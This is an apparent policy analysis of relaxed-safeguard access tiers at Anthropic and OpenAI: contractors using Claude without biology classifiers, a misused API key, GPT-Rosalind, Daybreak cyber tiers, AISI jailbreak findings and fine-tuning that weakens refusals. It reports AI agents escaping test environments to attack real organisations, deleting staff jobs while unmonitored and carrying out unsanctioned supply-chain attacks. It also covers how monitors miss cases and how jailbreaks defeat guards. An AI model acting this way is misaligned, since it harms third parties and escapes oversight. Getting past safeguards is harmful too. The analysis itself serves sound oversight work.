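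Anthropic measured something similar in the August report's appendix on monitoring, which evaluates an automated offline system that looks for misbehaviour by models its staff use internally. The first stage picks out suspicious cases, and the second removes common false alarms before researchers look at them. thezvi notes that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also threw out most of the real problems. The contractor search used a different model and different instructions, so these figures don't carry over. They do show how much a screen can miss when it is designed to produce a list short enough for people to read, and the contractor search kept only 1,197 transcripts out of 133 million exchanges.

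### The misused API key

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about a second problem on the same platforms. The company confirmed that a flaw had let a few of the vendors' workers get an API key, which they used to run models they hadn't been assigned. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. According to The Next Web, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for roughly two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without blocking classifiers for biological content.

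Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably weren't working on biological weapons, and would worry far more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a rival. A distilled model could have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

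The response was fast, taking ninety minutes from the tip, but the incident had gone undetected for several weeks until someone outside the company reported it. For exempt customers, Anthropic relies partly on monitoring for leaked keys and has published no figure for how quickly it notices one. This incident provides a detection time for a different tier, and it was slow. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic may watch customers' keys more closely than keys on its contractors' platforms, and the contractors may never have offered theirs for sale where a threat intelligence firm could find them.

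The tip arrived in the month that the classifier gap ended, but it is unclear from either account how Anthropic found the gap, or whether the investigation of one problem uncovered the other. If a routine audit found the gap, the same audit might find others, whereas a lucky discovery during an unrelated investigation would be much less reassuring.

### Why Anthropic changed February's rating

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons of known types as "very low but not negligible". For its stronger models, that rating depended on the guards, work to find and repair jailbreaks, controls against model theft, and manual vetting of anyone exempt from the guards. Most of these protections did not affect tens of thousands of contractors, because the guards were off for them, Anthropic had not vetted them, and they didn't need a jailbreak or a stolen copy of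 the model.

In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February to "low", even though its search had found no clear misuse. This is reasonable, because the rating reflects how likely a catastrophe was given the safeguards in place. The gap made one more likely than Anthropic had thought, even if nobody exploited it.

Anthropic also wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The Next Web considers this more important than the finding that the gap probably did no harm, and thezvi thinks Anthropic was right to make it the main worry. The reasoning is sound because the discovery showed that safeguards could be missing for a very large group without triggering an alert. Before then, Anthropic could treat eleven months without an alert as modest evidence that its safeguards were running everywhere they should.

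The size of the change is hard to interpret. thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk are strictly defined, so a step from one to the next could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase. It is also unclear from the two accounts how much of the step came from the known gap and how much from the possibility of other gaps.

Readers can easily confuse this revision with another in the same document, in which Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (the danger that a model itself acts harmfully) from very low to low. Most press coverage led with the misalignment change. That change had a different cause, recent incidents during cybersecurity tests, and applied to current models. A blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes the two revisions and describes the biological one as a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

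### Does the disclosure count for or against Anthropic?

On a favourable reading, the case shows that self-reporting works. Anthropic found an embarrassing failure, published figures that outsiders could use to criticise its search, and corrected a rating it had given itself six months earlier. It said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, was moderately positive because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to. Developers with the same problem may look better because they publish less.

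The less favourable reading is that Anthropic had not listed every route to the model and checked that its guards were running on each one. The February report named three groups of exempt users but not the contractors, which shows that the list of routes was incomplete. Anthropic had tested its guards for thousands of hours by then, but the hackers in its bug bounty were attacking a version of the model with the guards running, so that testing could not have revealed a platform without them.

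Outside scrutiny didn't fill the gap. METR (2026) reviewed only the February report's section on automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can call for an external review of the August report, but hadn't done so when the report came out.

Both readings can be right, since a company can be honest about the failures it finds but bad at finding them. The disclosure is strong evidence that Anthropic was honest in this case, but weaker evidence of its honesty in general, because readers can't see what the company left out. Anthropic asked a Claude model to review the misalignment part of the August report, and the model objected that the company had redacted an entire incident it considered among the most informative. thezvi's favourable verdict is also conditional on the published failures being representative.

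The second reading matters more for judging how well privileged tiers are protected. Self-reporting can only cover failures that a company has noticed, and Anthropic has been slow to notice several failures in controls it believed were working. The August report also describes filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data. According to thezvi, they had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. In another case, because of outdated instructions, an employee's agents (models working on their own) ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Staff found out only when the agents deleted other people's jobs.

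The cybersecurity incidents followed a similar course. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic began the review that found these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a similar one in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* that by September Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. The counts of organisations and evaluations don't measure quite the same thing, but the widening search is a reason not to treat the first pass through the contractors' transcripts as final.

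Anthropic has since made changes to address this type of failure among its own staff. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, and that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A similar control on the contractors' platforms would have to reject any request from outside the company that carried an internal-use flag.

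## OpenAI's biology model for vetted organisations

OpenAI deliberately relaxed its biology safeguards for one group of customers by training a separate model for them, whereas Anthropic's contractors used Claude without biology filters because of a mistake. OpenAI's model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, was released in June 2026. It is one of the few models for a privileged tier with its own system card, so outsiders can see what OpenAI measured before giving customers access.

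### How the model differs from GPT-5.5

OpenAI made the model by training GPT-5.5, its flagship model at the time, further on life sciences data. It trained the new model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and left out the automated monitors that can block unsafe answers to ordinary users in real time. The primary safeguard is trusted access instead.

The remaining refusals cover cyberattacks, as in GPT-5.5, and malicious requests for help with a weapon. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker might use exactly the same words to ask why a virus culture keeps dying, so an attacker who never reveals a motive may not trigger a refusal.

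Anthropic can end an exemption by switching a filter back on, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5's looser refusals are built into the model. If OpenAI becomes worried about a customer, it can add monitoring or withdraw access, but it would probably have to move the customer to another model to restore GPT-5.5's refusals.

### A growing group of customers

OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 through a trusted access programme for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) lists Amgen and Moderna among the companies OpenAI was working with. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

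OpenAI widened the programme quickly. In May, its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners working on biological defence. In June, alongside the 5.5 model, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced access for eligible organisations worldwide, with an OpenAI-managed workspace for those without an enterprise account. The model left research preview in September, and in October *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic labs.

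Neither the card nor the April and June announcements give the number of organisations or users. Anthropic, by contrast, published a ceiling for its largest exempt customer. The type of customer matters too, because a university lab with frequent student turnover may find the same terms harder to meet than a big drug company with security staff to manage accounts.

GPT-Rosalind-6 followed at the end of October. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers several new capability tests, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells. Its safeguards chapter has a section on "model behavior and system safeguards" in place of the 5.5 card's section on model-level boundaries, so OpenAI may have added protection outside the model.

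### What OpenAI measured

The 5.5 card has results for ten tests of biological and chemical ability. OpenAI used four to measure how useful the model is for research and six to measure abilities that could also help someone cause harm.

| Test | Purpose | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | Benefit | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | Benefit | 21.6% | 20.4% |
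| Applied life sciences research | Benefit | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Predicting the results of lab work | Benefit | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | Risk | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | Risk | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | Risk | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Risk | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Picking out proteins that bind a target | Risk | 3.1% | 0.4% |
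| Designing DNA sequences | Risk | 13.6% | 13.8% |

OpenAI writes that the new model meets or exceeds GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, but its own tables show the model slightly behind on two others. The gap amounts to one success in 550 prompts on the DNA test and about one question in 108 on the published protocols test.

The new model's biggest gain is on unpublished protocols, where it got about 14 more of the 156 questions right. Scientists with PhDs wrote these questions from procedures they had used, to test hands-on knowledge that isn't available online. A beginner trying to make a weapon would lack this kind of knowledge, so the gain deserves more attention than the small differences elsewhere.

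OpenAI rates both the new model and GPT-5.5 as High, but not Critical, for biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. The new model scored far below OpenAI's thresholds of 50% and 80% on the protein and DNA tests.

On these numbers, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is only somewhat more capable than GPT-5.5. Someone who stole an account would probably benefit more from the model refusing fewer requests than from its extra knowledge, but OpenAI published no measurement of its remaining refusals.

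OpenAI says it left out other results because, outside biology, the model's capabilities are comparable to GPT-5.5's and it had the same safety training. That is a fair reason not to repeat a test on hate speech, for example. But OpenAI changed the biology refusals, so GPT-5.5's results can't show how often GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses requests for help with a weapon, or how hard those refusals are to bypass.

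### What OpenAI described without a result

OpenAI relies on four kinds of control outside the model. The last column of this table gives a suggested way to measure how well each one works.

| Control | What OpenAI describes | A useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Review of the applicant's mission, intended use, governance and ability to control access; business verification and compliance screening outside government | Share of staged false applications that reviewers reject |
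| Customer security | Role-based access, administrator controls, insider risk controls, removal of users who no longer need the model | Time that accounts stay open after their owners leave |
| Monitoring | Automated classifiers, signals from accounts and organisations, information from customers, some specialist review | Share of staged misuse that it flags |
| Enforcement | Power to restrict access, demand fixes or revoke access | Time from a confirmed problem to the end of access |

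The card has no such measurement for any of them. Neither the card nor the April and June announcements describe a test of the vetting itself, such as submitting a false application or trying to log in with a stolen password. OpenAI may have run such tests privately. Its Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan and found that it "sufficiently mitigates" the risk of severe harm, but the card doesn't include the group's reasoning.

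### How OpenAI tests the default tier

Five weeks after the Rosalind card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described a far larger effort to test the safeguards for ordinary users. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100, a widely used AI chip, for about 80 years. Human experts and outside testers also looked for gaps. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests again.

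GPU-hours measure how much effort went into the search for jailbreaks, not how many it found, but OpenAI reports outcomes from other tests elsewhere in the card. One evaluation measures how often the model resists, in the worst case, attackers who adapt their approach over several turns of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the three GPT-5.6 models, did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive". Another evaluation plants hostile instructions in the output of search and other tools. Sol scored 0.91 on it, up from 0.70 for GPT-5.4.

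The first of these evaluations would suit GPT-Rosalind-5.5 particularly well. OpenAI runs it without the full set of production safeguards to isolate the model's own resistance. Rosalind's customers use their model in much the same state, with nothing to block an answer in real time, so the results would be close to what an attacker with a stolen account would face.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers the company's next flagship and has separate sections for static jailbreak tests and for attacks that unfold over a conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, reports that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked, and ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacking models. The overview gives no compute figure to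 compare with the 700,000 hours. Outsiders have also tested later default safeguards, for example in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This is the reverse of trusted access, and a similar feature could be useful in a Rosalind model because OpenAI could tighten refusals for one suspicious account without cutting off a whole company.

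### Does vetting make refusals unnecessary?

The case for loosening refusals is that they mostly get in the way of customers who are legitimate and supervised. OpenAI kept the refusals for malicious weapons requests. For everything else, the argument holds only if OpenAI has verified who the customer is, the people with access continue to mean well, nobody else gets their credentials, and someone would notice misuse.

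The public evidence is strongest on who the customers are. Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk are well-known drug companies, so there is little doubt that at least some customers are what they claim to be. Small firms with no track record are harder to check, and the managed workspace may bring in more of them. OpenAI vets organisations, but each organisation decides which of its staff have a legitimate need for the model.

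There is no comparable evidence that intentions stay the same. OpenAI requires customers to have insider risk controls and looks for material changes in how they use the model. But a scientist who decides to misuse the model may keep the same job and the same approved project. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that an insider, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

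OpenAI relies mainly on the customer to control credentials. The contract requires strong identity management and a process for removing people who no longer need access, and OpenAI tries to spot customers who fail to maintain these controls. It has published no audit of whether customers maintain them. The model is also available through an API, subject to approval, according to OpenAI's product page *Rosalind*. API keys are easy to copy, and the case of Anthropic's contractors shows that misuse of a key can go unnoticed for weeks.

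OpenAI gives more detail on how it would notice misuse. Automated classifiers don't block anything in real time, but they do provide signals for review. Specialists review high-risk activity only "where available", and the process depends on how the customer has deployed the model and what information OpenAI has. Some customers may get much less scrutiny than others as a result, and the card doesn't identify them. Monitoring would also come too late if, as thezvi suggested about Anthropic, an attacker needed only one conversation.

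The premise about noticing misuse is the most important of the four, because good monitoring would also catch many insiders and thieves. If monitoring fails, the model's remaining refusals are the last barrier OpenAI controls. Vetting is therefore not a good reason to leave those refusals untested, because they matter most when vetting has approved the wrong person or a legitimate customer's password has been stolen.

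### The case for the programme

A cautious developer's safeguards on public models can block a lot of useful, harmless biology work. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts that experts sorted by risk. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one model, from Anthropic rather than OpenAI, answered only about 37% of the benign prompts in October and 57% in early November.

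BioTIER's categories also support the general design of GPT-Rosalind-5.5. SecureBio would restrict a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, keep benign biology open to everyone, and give verified researchers access to a middle category of potentially risky research. A model that answers questions in the middle category for vetted scientists but still refuses those on the most dangerous topics would fit this scheme. Running the benchmark on the Rosalind models would show whether they answer and refuse the right questions.

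Some of that research protects people from biological attacks and pandemics. OpenAI argues that advanced AI should give defenders a meaningful advantage, and the biodefence programme supports work on early detection, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. A default model that refuses detailed questions about dangerous pathogens may not help much with this work. OpenAI also limited the added risk by not training GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or the creation of biological threats.

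The programme may also help the default tier, because without a separate route for scientists, OpenAI would be under more pressure to relax the safeguards for everyone. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it can release models widely while reserving the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity capabilities for trusted defenders.

Examples of successful research are weaker evidence that the model's refusals have been relaxed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026), nearly 2,000 copies of the model, working as agents, analysed the effects of disrupting 1,947 genes in mouse brains. The explanations they proposed still need lab tests. Analysing mouse genes doesn't obviously involve anything that a weapons filter would block.

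OpenAI could make a stronger case from the tests it has already run by reporting whether GPT-5.5 was tested with its refusals in place and how many of its failures were refusals. The Rosalind card gives neither detail. The nine-point gain on unpublished protocols might come from better knowledge, or from answering questions that GPT-5.5 refused. If refusals explain much of the gap, the default safeguards are blocking a good deal of help with scientists' ordinary lab work.

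## Cybersecurity access for vetted defenders

Many more people have a good reason to want relaxed safeguards for cybersecurity than for dangerous biology. Companies hire testers to break into their systems, and software makers often need a working *exploit* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to judge how urgent a repair is. A request to find weaknesses in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic try to tell them apart by checking who is asking. OpenAI approves individuals as well as organisations, so it has to vet a much more varied group than the drug companies that use GPT-Rosalind.

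### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began with a pilot in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme based on identity and trust, with a separate invitation-only programme for teams that needed more permissive models. A cyber version of GPT-5.4 followed, and in May OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that defend critical infrastructure.

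By then there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ with two sample requests. The first asks for a working exploit for a published flaw. GPT-5.5 refuses by default but writes the exploit for users with trusted access. The second asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses this even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. This second request gives the site's address but no evidence that the user has permission to attack it.

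In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme under the name Daybreak, with two levels above the default. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the system-level guards from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and do better at specialised work, such as finding flaws that a program's developers don't know about.

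OpenAI has measured how often the models complete different kinds of cyber request at each level. The figures below come from the August post and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. A dash means neither source gives a figure in its text.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, default | GPT-6 Astra, Blue | GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% | — |
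| Simulated attacks (red-teaming) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% | — |
| Advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login | 1.5% | 2.0% | — | 3.5% | 95.0% |

Blue makes a big difference to everyday security work but almost none to the advanced requests, which Red opens up almost completely.

OpenAI has since made its strongest general models harder to unlock. Astra, released in September, was the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. OpenAI's current help page lists the models each level covers.

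| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The Blue results for Astra in the September card therefore describe a configuration that only organisations approved for Red can now use.

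It is less clear what stays blocked. In May OpenAI said that trusted access would still block credential theft, malware deployment, hiding inside a system and attacks on third parties. The August post, however, includes a sample request for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies. Such a tool would be useful to a thief because cookies keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complies with the request, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol on Blue refuse. OpenAI's help page says some safeguards can still apply on Red but doesn't list them.

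### Who qualifies, and on whose behalf

Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. OpenAI checks their identity and considers how they plan to use the model. It announced that from September they would also need a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless on its own. In August OpenAI described Red as open to approved individuals too. They can no longer apply for it, though a few have it as an exception.

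Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company's security expertise and planned work. Approval alone doesn't change how the models behave. The company's administrators choose which groups or projects get Daybreak, and the user then has to turn it on. As with GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI lets the company choose which staff get access.

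In May, OpenAI let organisations attest that their logins resist phishing instead of using its own account protections. It has published no audit of these attestations. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI limits the danger from copied API keys by accepting requests only from approved network addresses. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention this restriction for the other models.

OpenAI forbids companies with Daybreak access from reselling it, building it into a product or letting outside users reach it through their accounts. The ban matters because a single careless security vendor could give a model that refuses fewer requests to thousands of people OpenAI has not vetted.

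OpenAI's help page from June told companies to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work. Now a company can use the same account for its customers, as long as it turns Daybreak on only for internal projects. This is more convenient, but one wrong project setting could expose customers to the relaxed model. OpenAI has not published a test of whether it would notice such a mistake.

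### The UK institute's jailbreaks

The best-known outside test of OpenAI's cyber safeguards took place before the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that AISI, the UK government's testing body, found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks.

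OpenAI doesn't say which access tier was tested, but the context suggests it was the default, since the result appears among the tests of the safeguards for the general launch. AISI also had a version of the model with reduced refusals, but in the card OpenAI mentions it only in connection with capability testing. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a pre-release version of the default safeguards, not to GPT-5.5 with trusted access or to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

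OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the finding, but AISI couldn't verify that the final setup fixed the problem because the version it was given to check had a configuration problem. Other outside testers found that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks from their own campaigns, but this doesn't show that it would have stopped AISI's attack.

AISI had more success against the next model. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 card that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the July launch, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. AISI could see much more of the safeguards' inner workings than a real attacker, so an outsider would probably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to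 find similar ones.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is more favourable, though OpenAI reports no AISI test of the model's safeguards. Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques for getting the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. The private firms' result is hard to compare with AISI's earlier ones because the testers and criteria were different.

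AISI's posts about Claude up to late October 2026 include an evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking ability and an investigation of Mythos 5's conduct, but their summaries don't describe any test of a Claude model's cyber safeguards. In February AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so such attacks don't always require hours of expert effort.

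### Why a default result does not carry over

If a developer removes a safeguard or lets the model give more kinds of answers, an attacker faces a different task, to which the earlier robustness result does not apply.

When Blue removes the system-level guards from GPT-5.6 Sol, completion of exploit requests rises from 5% to 90%, so those guards were doing nearly all the blocking. Completion of advanced requests barely changes, so the model's own refusals are enough to stop most people who ask directly. A Blue user who wants that kind of help still has to get past the refusals, but no longer the guards.

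OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of cybersecurity tasks, using the best jailbreak found by an automated search. With blocking turned off, the model completed about 83% of the tasks, with or without the jailbreak. With blocking on, and after OpenAI had made repairs, it completed none with the same jailbreak. This is a good result for the default tier, but it depends on the blocking. OpenAI wrote in July that trusted users would still face some blocks specific to cybersecurity, and in August that Blue "removes those guardrails". Outsiders can't tell from these statements exactly which blocks remain.

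The default results include the nearest thing to a published robustness result for Blue, although OpenAI doesn't present it as one. For Astra's card, OpenAI tested several models against a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with the production safeguards off, which is close to how GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Blue. On the cyber prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%, GPT-6 Sol 79.8% and Astra 91.5%. Attacking models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol probably understates its robustness in normal use.

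It can't replace a test of Red, because GPT-5.6-Cyber has had further training that changed its refusals. An attacker with a Red account would rarely need a jailbreak for the advanced requests, since the model completes 95% of them. It's unclear whether the model still refuses plainly criminal requests, and how hard those refusals are to defeat. The August post gives capability results for GPT-5.6-Cyber but no robustness results, and promises a system card "at a later date".

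The difference between tiers also grows over a long attack. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and that the effort required rises exponentially if an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one. This argument works well for the default tier. Suppose an attacker needs five exploits and asks for each one once, without disguise, and that the outcomes are independent. At Astra's completion rates, the chance of getting all five is less than one in 100 million on the default tier and about 66% on Blue. Real attackers would disguise their requests and try again, so these figures aren't estimates of actual risk, but they show that little of OpenAI's argument applies once the model allows most of the steps.

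OpenAI says it still monitors trusted users, which could make up for some of this. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber content, compared with 94.8% for biology. OpenAI gives no separate figure for trusted accounts, where honest testers routinely ask for exploits.

### Anthropic's two schemes

Anthropic also has two access routes. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to have fewer cybersecurity requests blocked on the general Claude models. This program is roughly equivalent to Blue. Project Glasswing, which gives selected partner organisations access to the Mythos models, is closer to Red.

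Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, so the good results for Fable 5's safeguards on cyberattack tasks don't apply to it. Protection depends mainly on Anthropic choosing its partners well and on those partners keeping their accounts secure. A few contractors who weren't partners had already gained access to the earlier Mythos Preview.

Vetting also can't protect against harm that the model causes on its own. AISI, a government body with specialist staff, would pass almost any vetting process, but during one of its routine cyber evaluations, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (one that tampers with software other people rely on). In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI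 models.

OpenAI acknowledges that this, as well as misuse, makes models with reduced safeguards riskier. It strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode in which an automated reviewer checks actions that need extra permissions. It also advises them to keep the model away from the open internet and sensitive systems. Much of this is only advice, so the protection depends on how careful each customer is.

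### Defenders' need for speed

The developers mainly argue that attackers will soon have similar tools whatever OpenAI and Anthropic do. AISI's measurements support this. In its tests, two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A defender who waits half a year for access may therefore lose most of the head start over attackers.

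Defenders also complain that the default models hinder their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. The benefits of access can be large. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel that could let someone gain extra privileges, and a flaw in Chrome that Google has since fixed. OpenAI's own staff led this work, so it shows that the model can help defenders but not that access needs to be wide. An executive at one customer, the security firm SpecterOps, said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort.

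The case for moving quickly is stronger for Blue than for Red. With Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra completed all of OpenAI's tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. Sol also did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting flaws, partly because its reports were more detailed. Most defenders can therefore get much of the benefit from a model that still refuses the most dangerous requests, and OpenAI recommends that they start with one.

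There is much less published evidence on vetting. OpenAI's system cards and announcements don't give the number of applications, rejections or revoked accounts, or estimate how often reviewers approve the wrong person or turn away a genuine defender. Both errors seem more likely in cybersecurity than in biology. An impostor can set up a plausible one-person security consultancy with a website and a laptop, whereas a fake vaccine laboratory takes more work. Honest researchers who work alone may have little paperwork to prove what they do.

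In May OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Its vetting deals mostly with who the user is. A verified penetration tester can still attack a company that never hired them, and OpenAI relies on legal promises and monitoring to prevent this. Astra's card lists stolen trusted accounts and use outside the approved scope among the threats OpenAI considers, but reports no test of either.

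Vetting errors may have mattered less in early 2026. If experts could jailbreak the default safeguards within hours, a skilled attacker had little reason to submit a false application. Astra's default safeguards appear to be much stronger, which makes a fraudulent or stolen trusted account more attractive to attackers.

The need for speed made it reasonable to launch the pilot before anyone had measured how well the vetting worked. It is a weaker reason for having published no error rates ten months later, because OpenAI could measure them without delaying any defender's access. If it thoroughly reinvestigated 300 randomly chosen approved accounts and found no impostors, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all approved accounts belonged to impostors, provided the second check was good enough to recognise them.

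## Fine-tuning services

OpenAI relaxes refusals for biologists and security researchers it approves. Customers who retrain a model through a fine-tuning service can weaken its refusals too, on purpose or by accident. Most customers want something harmless, such as a model that writes in an insurer's house style. Developers describe checks meant to catch customers with harmful aims, but most of the public evidence on how well they work comes from research papers.

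### What the customer does

Fine-tuning takes little expertise. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads at least ten examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. OpenAI says it sees improvements from as few as 50 to 100 examples. It uses the examples to update the model's weights, which can take minutes or hours. The customer can then use the resulting private version of the model through the API like any other.

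In another method, described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies an automated grader instead of sample answers. The service has the model attempt each prompt several times, scores the attempts with the grader, and trains the model towards the highest-scoring answers.

With either method, the customer gets a model that nobody tested for the system card. Suppose an insurer uploads 80 old claims and the letters its staff wrote in reply. None of them mentions weapons or fraud, but the training adjusts the same weights that produce the model's refusals. If the original model refused 95% of harmful requests, the insurer's version might refuse more or fewer. A classifier guard would still work, but Anthropic doesn't list guards among its protections for the less capable models that its fine-tuning checks cover.

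*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely reduced a model's safety. One possible explanation, from *DataShield* (2026), is that models could still recognise harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning but had become more compliant in general. A developer therefore has to check whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, not just ask it whether a request is harmful.

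### Which models customers can fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and in July it cut off organisations that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned version of them. An earlier edition of OpenAI's schedule, *Deprecations*, set an October 2026 shutdown for fine-tuned versions of several other models, including o4-mini, the only one that supported reinforcement fine-tuning.

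By contrast, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, is letting current customers continue to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A Microsoft employee, davevoutila (2026), announced this in February 2026 in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Hundreds of customers had already run trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) through fine-tuned versions.

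The most useful comparison for Google and Anthropic is the safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The index compared eight AI companies in late 2025. The table combines its findings with the later notices from OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Developer | Service | Models that customers could fine-tune | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers | November 2026 |
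| OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for current customers | February 2026 |
| Google | Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro and four smaller Gemini models | Late 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Late 2025 |

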